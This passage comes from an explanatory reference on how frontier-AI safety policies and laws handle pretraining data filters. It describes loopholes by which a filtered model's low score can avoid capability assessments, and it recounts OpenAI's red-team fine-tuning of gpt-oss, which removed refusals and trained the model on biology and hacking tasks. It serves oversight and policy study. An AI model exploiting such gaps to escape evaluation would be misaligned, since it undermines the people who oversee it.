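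A filtered model could avoid this scrutiny at an earlier stage. Anthropic required the full assessment only if a model was notably more capable than the last one to receive it, or after six months of improvements in elicitation. "Notably" meant at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, the amount of extra training that would produce the same improvement on relevant tests. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10 times the computing power of its predecessor, but a filter causes a 30-fold slowdown on weapons biology, as document filtering did on medicine in Rathi and Radford's largest model. On that subject, the increase in effective compute is

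10 / 30 ≈ 0.33,

so the new model looks weaker than the old one. Anthropic planned to average over broader subjects such as coding and science, so a narrow filter wouldn't lower the overall figure this much. The six-month rule would also trigger a full assessment eventually, and the official in charge of the policy could order one at any time.

Anthropic also described what to do if a model needed ASL-3 protections that weren't ready. One temporary measure was to switch to a model that was less capable in the relevant domain, which could be a model trained on filtered data. Its limited knowledge of that domain would then count as a safeguard and would have to give the same level of assurance as the missing protections. If Anthropic had released only the filtered model from the start, the same limited knowledge would have led to a low capability score instead.

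### Risk Reports

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The latest version in its changelog, 3.4, took effect in July 2026. The policy no longer contains the criteria for capability tests, including the rule about mechanisms that obscure capabilities. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each model covered, the report presents evidence of its capabilities, describes the mitigations and how well they work, and estimates the remaining risk.

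This settles part of the problem, because a Risk Report covers every publicly deployed model, including a filtered model with a low biology score. The report is also a natural place to discuss how well the filter would withstand an attack. Anthropic can report that a model scores 45 as trained and 68 after expensive fine-tuning without deciding which score is the "real" capability.

Listing a filter as a mitigation also makes a developer somewhat more accountable for it. If a Risk Report describes a mitigation, Anthropic has to keep using it or report noteworthy changes. Under the same rule, a company that had listed the exclusion of journal papers from training as a mitigation would have to tell readers if it later trained on them and the change was noteworthy.

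But weighing capabilities and mitigations together makes it possible to count the same safeguard twice. An analyst could treat the score of 45 as evidence that the model is weak at biology, then lower the estimated risk again because the company filtered its biology data, even though the filter had already reduced the score from 72 to 45. To avoid this, the analyst has to either start from the counterpart's 72 and subtract the filter's effect, or start from 45 and consider only how easily an attacker could reverse that effect.

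Version 3.4 has no rule on which version of a model Anthropic must test, and it doesn't mention data filtering or unlearning. It calls for mitigations in three areas: security, deployment safeguards and alignment. A pretraining filter doesn't clearly belong to any of them, though Anthropic must also include any other considerations material to its analysis.

Anthropic also still has thresholds. For systems that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, it plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. A second threshold, for novel weapons, concerns what a well-resourced team could do "using the model". A team with, for instance, millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top programmes could afford the $1 million fine-tuning run that raises the invented model to 68, but it isn't clear whether retraining the model counts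 as using it. Anthropic is more explicit in its recommendations for the whole industry, where it asks developers to account for stolen or modified weights.

In practice, a low capability rating can still reduce attention to safeguards. In the February report, Anthropic gave little detail on the protections for its less capable models, explaining that their limited capabilities made the catastrophic risk low. It judged that these models would contribute little risk even if attackers had full access to them. That argument is reasonable for models that are weak in general, but for a filtered model it would need evidence from fine-tuning, because attackers with full access could retrain the model.

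Since Opus 4, Anthropic has required ASL-3 protections for any model with similar or greater general capabilities. A generally capable model with a gap in its biology knowledge would therefore get these protections by default, as long as Anthropic judged its general capabilities from a broad enough set of tests.

Anthropic treats inability more like a safeguard when the danger comes from the model itself. Its industry recommendations allow developers to rely heavily on a model's limitations at first when arguing that it won't commit serious sabotage. They list monitoring and internal restrictions together with tests showing that the model couldn't carry out irreversible sabotage. Like OpenAI, Anthropic doesn't specify how long such an inability has to last if it comes from filtered training data.

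Outsiders may not learn about a filter at all. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the Risk Reports as valuable for transparency but still largely reliant on self-reporting. Anthropic can redact technical details of its training methods, although version 3.4 of the policy requires it to disclose that it has done so. For example, the February report's list of ASL-3 mitigations includes classifiers, access controls, security for the weights and one item that is entirely redacted. An outside reviewer would see nearly everything. However, Anthropic must arrange a review only if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one.

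### Google DeepMind's three phrases

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, follows the usual order of risk management. Staff first assess "inherent risk", the risk a model poses before mitigations, by comparing its capabilities with set levels. If the model reaches one of these levels, they add mitigations and assess the residual risk.

Google DeepMind describes the first step in three slightly different ways. It defines critical levels as those at which models could pose severe risk "without additional mitigations", or "absent mitigation measures", and its staff assess whether a model might contribute to a risk "without appropriate mitigations". "Additional" suggests that testers can leave a built-in filter in place and ask whether the model needs anything more, which gives 45. "Absent mitigation measures" suggests removing every mitigation, which gives 72.

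The difference matters because Google DeepMind applies some mitigations throughout a model's life, including during training and, where appropriate, before the model reaches any of the levels. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the previous version, it described this as part of its standard approach to developing models. So the company produces models whose "inherent" risk already reflects a mitigation.

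Google DeepMind probably intends its capability levels to apply to the model as trained, including the effects of any data filtering. It reasons that a model below all the levels poses acceptable risk because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to severe harm. This reasoning is about the actual model and wouldn't make sense for an unfiltered counterpart. Only models that reach a level go through a residual risk assessment, so a filter that keeps a model below every level doesn't receive one.

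Even if the model did reach a critical capability level, the filter would be hard to classify under Google DeepMind's framework. The framework divides mitigations into security measures, which protect the weights, and deployment measures, such as safety fine-tuning and monitoring, which are meant to counter the misuse or misaligned expression of critical capabilities. A filter reduces the model's capability itself.

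Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment if a new version of a model has become materially more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier conclusion. To decide this, staff consider characteristics such as the model's origin, size and scores on general tests. For a filtered model, general scores are a poor guide, because fine-tuning on medical papers could restore much of the missing biology while barely changing those scores. Staff may also run a light version of the dangerous-capability tests, which would be much more likely to reveal the improvement.

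Google DeepMind's April 2026 update could still cover some filtered models because it added "tracked capability levels", which identify significant risks below the critical levels in areas including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the invented scale had a tracked level at 40, the filtered model, at 45, would reach it and receive a proportionate risk assessment. The tracked level wouldn't distinguish this model from an ordinary one with the same score, but it would prompt a risk assessment of both. OpenAI had removed its own lower levels a year before Google DeepMind's update.

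### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and helped develop the idea of these policies, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine companies set capability thresholds. Seven, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon but not xAI, say they intend to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing.

Amazon's definition reverses Anthropic's old burden of proof. Amazon applies safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a critical threshold, whereas Anthropic, under version 2.2, applied them unless it could demonstrate that the model had not. The two rules usually give the same result for a model far above or below the threshold, but they give different results for a filtered model that scores 45, against a threshold of 60, in tests without serious fine-tuning. Amazon's wording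 requires nothing more, because no evaluation has demonstrated that the model crosses the threshold. Anthropic's would have required stronger safeguards until someone tested the model with serious fine-tuning.

Microsoft sorts models into low, medium, high and critical risk. Its definition of low risk for weapons, as quoted by METR, covers a model that either doesn't respond to questions about attacks or responds only with public information. Read literally, this includes both a model that refuses and a model that knows nothing. The elicitation Microsoft commits to should distinguish the two, because good testers would get past the refusals. If the testers also fine-tuned the model on the missing subject, they would be able to tell a deep data filter from a shallow one.

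Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. This compares the model with the attacker's other tools, rather than with a version of itself that lacks safeguards. A model trained on filtered data would count as dangerous only if it offered, perhaps after retraining, something that other tools did not. Its unfiltered counterpart would matter little unless somebody had released a similar model. Meta would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and Meta couldn't mitigate the risk, so filtering could in principle also count as a mitigation at that later stage.

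xAI's framework refers to quantitative thresholds and metrics that the company may use, and METR observes that xAI relies on quantitative benchmarks more heavily than most. A fixed benchmark score is easy for outsiders to check, but it gives the same result for a model with a shallow gap in its knowledge and one with a deep gap. The filter would simply lower the score.

### The answers side by side

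In the table, "silent" means the policy doesn't address the point, and "open" means the company's definition of its thresholds doesn't settle it. The entries for the last four companies reflect their policies as of December 2025.

| Framework | Version of the model tested | Filtering or unlearning as a mitigation | Does a filtered model's score count toward the threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
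| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Without mechanisms that obscure capabilities, and allowing for attackers' fine-tuning | Open; the example is harmlessness training | Yes, on the likelier reading, if realistic attacks don't raise it too far |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Silent | Silent | Silent; Risk Reports weigh capabilities and mitigations together |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | "Without appropriate mitigations" | Open; the examples are safety fine-tuning and monitoring | Probably yes |
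| Meta | Full capabilities | Open | Probably yes, compared with other tools |
| Microsoft | Full capabilities | Open | Probably yes |
| Amazon | Full capabilities | Open | Probably yes |
| xAI | Open | Open | Probably yes |

Most entries in the right-hand column are "probably" because these companies define thresholds by what a model can do, and a filtered model is the only one available to test. They don't appear to have considered a filter and decided that its effect should count.

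The Frontier Model Forum's shared industry guidance counts filtering and unlearning as mitigations more clearly than most companies' frameworks do. But it places mitigations after the capability assessment, so a developer that filters its training data before that assessment would naturally test the filtered model and count its score as the pre-mitigation capability.

METR's common elements have a similar gap. METR describes full elicitation as testing that doesn't underestimate a model's capabilities. A score of 45 for the filtered model could meet that description even if a thief could retrain it to score 68. METR describes deployment mitigations as preventing unauthorised use of a model's dangerous capabilities, and a successful filter leaves few such capabilities to use. A company could probably include all nine elements in its policy without mentioning that it filters its training data.

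## What laws, codes and public bodies require

Companies have less freedom to leave a data filter out of their safety documents when the law specifies what they must report. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as helping people make weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. The Act describes these duties only in general terms. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns them into specific practices that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act.

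The Code, published in July 2025, is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list. The Commission asks companies that haven't signed to report how they intend to comply with the AI Act.

### Filtering is first on the list of mitigations

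Measure 5.1 of the Code gives eight examples of safety mitigations. The first is "filtering and cleaning training data", and the others include output filters, refusal training and staged access. This gives a regulator a clear basis for treating a data filter as a mitigation. Most company frameworks don't provide that basis.

The accompanying example is removing data that might teach a model to write out reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, which is a bad tendency rather than dangerous knowledge. This gives a company only a weak argument that filtering out weapons papers is something else. The example is just an illustration, and elsewhere in the Code Samwald and colleagues encourage methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical capabilities, which is what a good virology filter is meant to do. The choice of example is still a little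 odd, because O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better against precise knowledge than against general tendencies.

Under the same measure, mitigations must be robust enough to withstand attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model. This is a demanding standard for a filter, since the developer must know how quickly the model relearns the missing subject. Tying the standard to the release method is sensible, because a filter that an attacker could undo for $80, as Maiwald and colleagues did with their protein models, might be adequate for a model behind an API that doesn't offer fine-tuning but would do little for a model with published weights.

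### Capability tiers and a safety margin

Signatories must divide each major risk into tiers and describe the mitigations a model will need at each tier. Measure 4.1 requires the tiers to be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, though companies can add other factors. As in most company frameworks, a pretraining filter could keep a model in a low tier and so reduce the other protections it needs.

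The Code requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for three kinds of uncertainty: the model may improve after the tests, the tests may have missed some of its ability, and someone may get around the mitigations. If filtering the pretraining data counts as a mitigation, the margin must cover the chance that someone undoes its effects.

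In this reference's notation, the margin for an attacker with budget b should be at least

R(b) − A,

which is recoverable capability minus as-trained capability. For the invented model, that is 52 − 45 = 7 points against an attacker with $1,000, and 68 − 45 = 23 points against one with $1 million. The model's as-trained score is 15 points below the threshold of 60, so the smaller margin leaves it below the threshold and the larger one puts it above. The Code doesn't set a number. The company chooses the margin and has to justify it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

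### The version with the fewest mitigations

Under Measure 3.5, a signatory that has released a model must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version. It must also give them access to the corresponding version "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented" for the risk in question, such as a helpful-only version "if it exists". Pre-release testers should get similar access where appropriate.

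If a filtered model has no unfiltered version, the version with the fewest mitigations is the filtered model without its refusals. The filtering is still a mitigation, but the company has no less-mitigated version to provide. Evaluators of the invented model would measure 45, and nobody would have to build the unfiltered counterpart that scores 72. Read literally, "if it exists" doesn't even require a company to make a helpful-only version, although the Code's rules on elicitation would make it hard to defend testing a model that keeps refusing.

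The rules are less clear if the company did pretrain an unfiltered counterpart. Under the Code's glossary, models with different safety mitigations can count as versions of the same model, which suggests that evaluators should get the counterpart too. But under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run and includes whatever the same company later does to the model. A counterpart from a second pretraining run would then be a different model, and the company could keep it private.

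The answer is clearer for some other built-in safeguards. A checkpoint saved before unlearning comes from the same pretraining run as the finished model, so it is a version with fewer mitigations. So are Roland and colleagues' modular models with the restricted modules switched on. A company that uses either method may therefore have to give evaluators its most dangerous version, while a company that filters its data has no such version to give. This is awkward because unlearning and modular models make it easier to measure what the safeguard achieved.

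### How hard testers have to try

The Code's rules on elicitation, in Appendix 3, go further than its rules on access. Testers must use state-of-the-art methods, such as fine-tuning, and must at least match the ability of likely misusers. The glossary defines elicitation as enhancing a model's capabilities to measure the full range that "can likely be attained". That range is close to recoverable capability. If a likely attacker could retrain the invented model, a score of 45 wouldn't describe everything the attacker could attain.

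The Code's definition depends on what someone could attain, and it makes no exception for knowledge that comes from outside the model. This counts against an argument a company could make, as Li and Liu's distinction would suggest, that teaching a model a missing subject creates a capability rather than eliciting one.

Like most company frameworks, the Code sets no fixed budget for these attacks. The closest figure is in its security rules, which require companies to protect their weights against outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on an operation. That figure covers only the theft, but a group that could afford it could presumably also spend a few hundred dollars, and perhaps much more, on fine-tuning the stolen model.

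Tests also have to match how people are expected to use the model, including the tools it will have. If a company plans to connect a filtered model to web search, testing it only offline isn't enough, because search can supply some of what the filter removed.

Under a separate rule, the more a company's decision to accept a risk depends on a mitigation, the more thoroughly the company must test that mitigation, including with fine-tuning attacks. For the invented model, that decision depends heavily on the filter.

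The company could still claim that it relied on the model's low capability rather than on a mitigation. That claim would be harder to defend under the Code than under OpenAI's framework, because the Code's rules on testing mitigations also apply to models that haven't crossed a threshold. But Samwald and colleagues don't explicitly address a low score that itself results from a mitigation, so the company would have some room to argue.

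### What the company has to report

Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report before they release a model. They have to do this for every model with systemic risk, even one that scores badly on biology. The report must cover:

- how the company trained the model, including its data, and how this differs from the company's other models
- every safety mitigation, how it meets the standard for robustness, and its limitations
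- why the remaining risks are acceptable, with the safety margin
- foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail

The company has to explain any data filter it used, so the filter should appear in the report whether or not it kept the model below a threshold. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, using a filter does not by itself require an explanation.

The company must also compare the risks with mitigations in place to the risks with "the model fully elicited". Like OpenAI's old pair of ratings, this comparison can leave out the filter's effect. To show that effect, the company would have to estimate the capability of the model's unfiltered counterpart, which the Code doesn't require.

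If further fine-tuning or new tools materially change a filtered model's capabilities, the company must update the report before releasing the new version.

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Companies publish summaries of their Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. They must describe their mitigations in the summary, but only at a high level, so a company might disclose that it filtered its data without explaining what it removed or how well the filter worked.

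### A shortcut for similar models

A company can avoid some of this work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out, with no reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable. The new model qualifies for a particular risk if it meets three conditions in Appendix 2:

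- It creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- It has no known differences, including in capabilities and safety mitigations, that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

A qualifying model doesn't need outside evaluations of that risk, and the company doesn't have to give outsiders the version with the fewest mitigations.

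Suppose a company has an old, generally weak model that scores 45 on the invented biology scale. Its new model is much stronger in general but also scores 45, because the company filtered the new model's training data. Spending $1 million on fine-tuning might raise the old model only to 50, because it is bad at reasoning, but raise the new one to 68.

The third condition should prevent the company from treating these models as equally safe. The word "known" could be a loophole, because a company that has never tried fine-tuning the new model may not know about the difference. But the company must also have no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk is greater, and must leave a wide enough margin for missing information. Published experiments on filtered models already give the company grounds to check.

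The rules on security are better suited to filtered models. A company doesn't have to meet the Code's security requirements for a model that is less capable than one with public weights. This exemption makes sense because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. The comparison covers more than biology, so a leading model with a gap in its biology knowledge would still need protection. This broader comparison avoids the circular reasoning in OpenAI's framework.

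### Computing power determines which models are covered

These duties apply only to models that the law classifies as having systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore belongs in this class, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. For many language models, the European Commission suggests estimating the number of operations as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

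where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The content of the tokens doesn't matter. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models each had 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of pretraining, so both come to about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, far below the threshold.

Filtering makes little difference for a large model either. Training a model with 200 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. If a filter removed 8% of the tokens and the developer didn't replace them, training would still take about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, well over the threshold. Only a model already close to the threshold could fall below it through filtering.

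Some safeguards increase the computing total, because the Commission counts all computing that directly changes the weights. Glarou and Jaggi inserted one suppression step after every 50 ordinary steps. If each suppression step uses about as much computing as an ordinary one, the method adds roughly 2% to the total.

When a company distills a model, it doesn't have to count the computing that went into the teacher, but if the student starts from existing weights, it has to count the training behind those weights. In Lee and colleagues' method, the company would therefore count the original training if the student keeps any part of the old model, but not if it starts from random weights. The threshold could treat two students differently even if they behaved almost identically. A company might not be able to use this to escape classification, because the Commission also regards later development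 by the same company as part of one model's lifecycle.

Some companies want a higher threshold. Euronews (2025) reported that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, called the current one outdated. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

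### Using a filter to contest the classification

A company whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model is an exception. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the company must show that the model doesn't present systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". A data filter might seem to be such a characteristic.

The Commission's guidelines distinguish between two arguments a company might make. If the company argues that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, meaning that it doesn't match the most advanced models, the Commission strongly advises it to include anything that affects capability, and specifically mentions "data curation and processing techniques". If the company argues that the model has those capabilities but presents no systemic risk, the Commission doesn't accept mitigations as grounds, whether already applied or only planned.

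The same filter could therefore be evidence under the first argument and inadmissible under the second. The likely results are:

| The company's argument | Would it work? |
| --- | --- |
| Refusals and classifiers stop people from misusing the model | No, because these are mitigations |
| The model matches the leading ones, but a filter removed its knowledge of virology | Probably not, because the model still has high-impact capabilities and the filter is a mitigation |
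| The training data was so narrow that the model is far behind the leading ones | Possibly, with good test results or forecasts |

The second row describes the most relevant filtered models. Developers who filter for safety try to remove one dangerous subject and keep everything else, and the better they succeed, the more clearly the model still matches competing models in other subjects. A filter would help a company contest the classification only if it made the model much weaker overall.

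The company bears the burden of proof. To rebut the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities, it must present arguments that clearly call that presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the computing threshold. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the company must notify it again when any of the relevant facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The Act's criteria, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include the tools a model can use and its "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks". Both are relevant to filtered models, because a search tool can supply missing facts and a model that learns new subjects easily may take an attacker little effort to retrain. The Commission could use these criteria to consider recoverable capability, although they weren't written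 for models with built-in safeguards.

The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the AI Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on its own guidelines. The Commission's main enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, and require a company to add mitigations or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a Model Report didn't explain a filter well, the Commission could test the filter directly.

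### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) leaves much more for companies to decide. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and the total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. If the developer of such a model has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish a safety framework and follow it.

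The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and how it then applies mitigations based on the results. The law's requirements for frameworks don't specify whether the company should test the model before or after mitigations, and don't mention data filtering. A company could test the filtered model in the invented example, get a result of 45 and conclude that it needs no further protection.

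The law gives some support to a broader reading. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers risks from storing a model as well as from using or releasing it, and theft is an obvious danger of storage. Its definition of deployment includes giving the model to others to modify. A careful company would therefore consider what someone could do by retraining the weights, but the law doesn't require a fine-tuning test or specify an attacker's budget.

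The law also excludes risks from information that is already public in substantially similar form. If a filtered model repeats a passage from an article it found through web search, that passage alone wouldn't count. The exclusion is less likely to cover advice the model produces by combining many papers, because that advice may not appear in any public source.

The rule most likely to affect a filtered model may be the one against misleading statements. Suppose a company announced that its model lacked dangerous biological capability, based on the score of 45, when its staff had raised the score to 68 with $1 million of fine-tuning. Leaving out the second result could make the announcement materially misleading. However, the law protects a company's good-faith statements if they are reasonable in the circumstances. A company that had never tried fine-tuning could use that defence more easily,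 so the rule may discourage the test that would reveal the capability.

When New York's RAISE Act was still a bill, it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. California has neither qualifier, though a model still has to contribute materially to the harm. The difference could matter if somebody stole a filtered model and retrained it, because under the New York bill the developer could argue that the thief's training had caused the harm. That argument would be stronger if restoring the missing knowledge took $1 million and expert help than if it took $80 and a public dataset.

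## How released models with built-in safeguards were assessed

To decide whether to release a model, a developer needs some idea of how hard it would be to restore a missing capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have each released a model after trying to limit a dangerous capability during training. OpenAI tested what an attacker could recover but had only a rough estimate of the effect of its data changes. Moonshot measured the effect of its data removal well but published nothing on how easily an attacker could reverse it.

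### gpt-oss and the attack on it

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. According to Wallace and colleagues, the company used filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, to remove harmful material from the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It also cut several biology datasets in that data roughly in half. During post-training, it taught the models to refuse harmful requests.

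In the model card, OpenAI asked whether an adversary could fine-tune the larger model to the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, which is a question about recoverable capability. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI could answer both questions without knowing what the model would have scored if it had been trained on unfiltered data.

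For the biology attack, Wallace and colleagues removed gpt-oss's refusals and then used reinforcement learning to train it on biology problems while it browsed the web. The training material included public question sets, a collection on tacit laboratory knowledge, and the browsing data used for OpenAI's Deep Research tool. Early trials had shown that the model trailed human experts most at debugging laboratory protocols, so the team had o3, another OpenAI model, insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

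One test used long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. After the attack, it scored above the 20% that Wallace and colleagues give as an approximate score for human experts. Even with the extra training, it did worse than the experts at debugging protocols.

The team compared the attacked model with a version of o3 that didn't refuse. The attacked model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three in-house tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On those, the attacked model averaged about the same as o3 and 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing.

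The other open-weight rivals were Kimi K2 (an earlier Moonshot model) and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The attacked model was generally the strongest of the group in biology, though often by very little. It clearly led on a new test built from 52 laboratory protocols that specialists had used and that weren't available online. Even the original gpt-oss beat the rivals on that test, so the lead didn't depend on the attack.

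Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browsing tool, and less came from the specialised training. The resource-intensive attack therefore mainly revealed what the model could already do with web search once it stopped refusing. The smaller gain from specialised training could mean that the model had little capability left to elicit, or that reinforcement learning was the wrong way to teach it missing facts. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, since many harmful capabilities depend on combining knowledge rather than on reasoning.

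The cybersecurity attack achieved even less. The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites that contained the solutions so that the model couldn't look them up. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless it had hints.

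gpt-oss had never refused on the cyber tests, so refusals couldn't explain these results. Its failures were mostly general, such as giving up too early or wasting time on slow commands. The team estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but making that many would be risky for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

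### Below High, but by how much?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b didn't reach High in either area, even after fine-tuning with the company's own training methods. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

OpenAI placed the attacked gpt-oss below High in large part because it mostly scored below o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High. This was a sensible use of limited evidence, but it depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly and doesn't establish how far below the threshold either model was. ChatGPT Agent would have been a useful second comparison because OpenAI had treated it as High in biology only weeks earlier. Wallace and colleagues mention that decision but don't include ChatGPT Agent among their comparison models.

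OpenAI's researchers are fairly open that a better attack might get more out of the model. Their datasets were small and left out some skills, including exploiting previously unreported software flaws. Their tools were also basic, and other researchers have had more success by letting a model divide work among several agents. These limits are serious because OpenAI can't withdraw the weights if someone finds a stronger attack later.

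Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of releases could reach High without any one of them standing out. OpenAI's first question, about an absolute threshold, was therefore the more important of the two.

### What the halved biology data did

Wallace and colleagues used o4-mini as a stand-in for a gpt-oss trained on its full biology data. They expected it to do better at biology than the actual gpt-oss, which was trained on less of that data, but the two models performed about equally well. They concluded that reducing the data had no substantial effect.

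This is less surprising than it sounds, because halving a dataset leaves a lot of text to learn from. Suppose a model's error on a subject is proportional to D^(−0.1), where D is the amount of relevant text and the exponent is only an illustration. Halving D multiplies the error by

2^0.1 ≈ 1.07,

an increase of 7%. Removing 99% of the text multiplies it by 100^0.1, or about 1.58. A filter that catches nearly everything could have a large effect even if halving the data has almost none.

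The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the filter for hazardous material. The only difference in biology data that Wallace and colleagues identify between the two models is that gpt-oss's biology datasets were halved. They therefore had a rough estimate of gpt-oss's score with the full datasets, but not of its score without the filter.

The results suggest that attackers may not make quick gains by pretraining gpt-oss further on biology text. This is plausible for the halved datasets, because the halving removed little capability and so left little for further training to restore. The result is reassuring about attackers, but it also reflects how little effect the safeguard had.

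Further pretraining on the filtered-out documents would have been the most direct test of the filter, but Wallace and colleagues didn't try it. Maiwald and colleagues later used a similar attack on their protein models and restored almost all of the missing performance. If OpenAI had kept the removed documents, it could have run the test more easily than most attackers, who would have had to find or assemble them.

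### Claude Opus 4.7 and a reduction of unknown size

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, a week after announcing Project Glasswing, which concerns the risks and benefits of AI for cybersecurity. Anthropic was keeping its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, on limited release and wanted to try new cyber safeguards on less capable models first, starting with Opus 4.7. In the launch text in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, Anthropic says that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. It also added safeguards that automatically detect and block high-risk requests.

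To reduce a capability "differentially" is to reduce it more than the model's other capabilities. The term doesn't specify a method, so Anthropic could have filtered documents, left hacking exercises out of reinforcement learning, or trained the model to forget what it had learned. The method affects which tests make sense, because comparing the model with an earlier checkpoint would show the effect of unlearning but not of a pretraining filter. The word "experimented" also leaves open whether the effort worked.

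Testing a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction would have measured its effect directly, but it is unclear whether Anthropic did this. The launch text describes the model's cyber capabilities as less advanced than those of Mythos Preview. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judges them similar to those of Opus 4.6, the previous model. Neither comparison isolates the reduction's effect. Mythos Preview is more capable in general, so it would probably have led in cybersecurity anyway, and Opus 4.6 came from an earlier round of training.

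The comparison with Opus 4.6 offers a clue about the reduction's effect. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports large improvements in other areas, including a rise from 57.1% to 80.6% on a test of reasoning about documents. Better coding usually improves hacking ability, so one would expect it to have risen too. If it stayed about the same, the reduction may have cancelled out the expected improvement. But a score can also stay flat because the test is too easy or because the testers made less effort to bring out the model's ability. A developer could make the comparison more useful by plotting cyber scores against coding scores for its earlier models and measuring how far the new model falls below the trend.

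The reduction in cyber capability probably mattered little for the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In its system card for Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, Anthropic says it assessed three areas under the policy: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment. It describes the cyber tests separately, so a model that was much worse at hacking would still have to pass the same assessments in those three areas.

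Mowshowitz accepts the simpler argument that if Mythos Preview doesn't trigger the policy's thresholds, a less capable model shouldn't either. This argument suits a model with a built-in safeguard because it doesn't depend much on the safeguard lasting. An attacker who reversed the capability reduction would probably still have a model weaker than Mythos Preview. The argument is less useful for deciding how widely to release the model. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview but made Opus 4.7 generally available, which let many more people try to misuse it.

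Anthropic used much the same comparison for Opus 4.8. It concluded that the model didn't advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risk remained low given its current mitigations. The model's card also gives cyber results with and without safeguards, which helps show how much the removable safeguards block. As with OpenAI's old pair of ratings, though, the difference between the two scores leaves out the effect of anything done in training.

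### Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with and without the data

Moonshot AI published the comparison that is missing for Opus 4.7. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API, and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes the company's work on hacking skills in detail.

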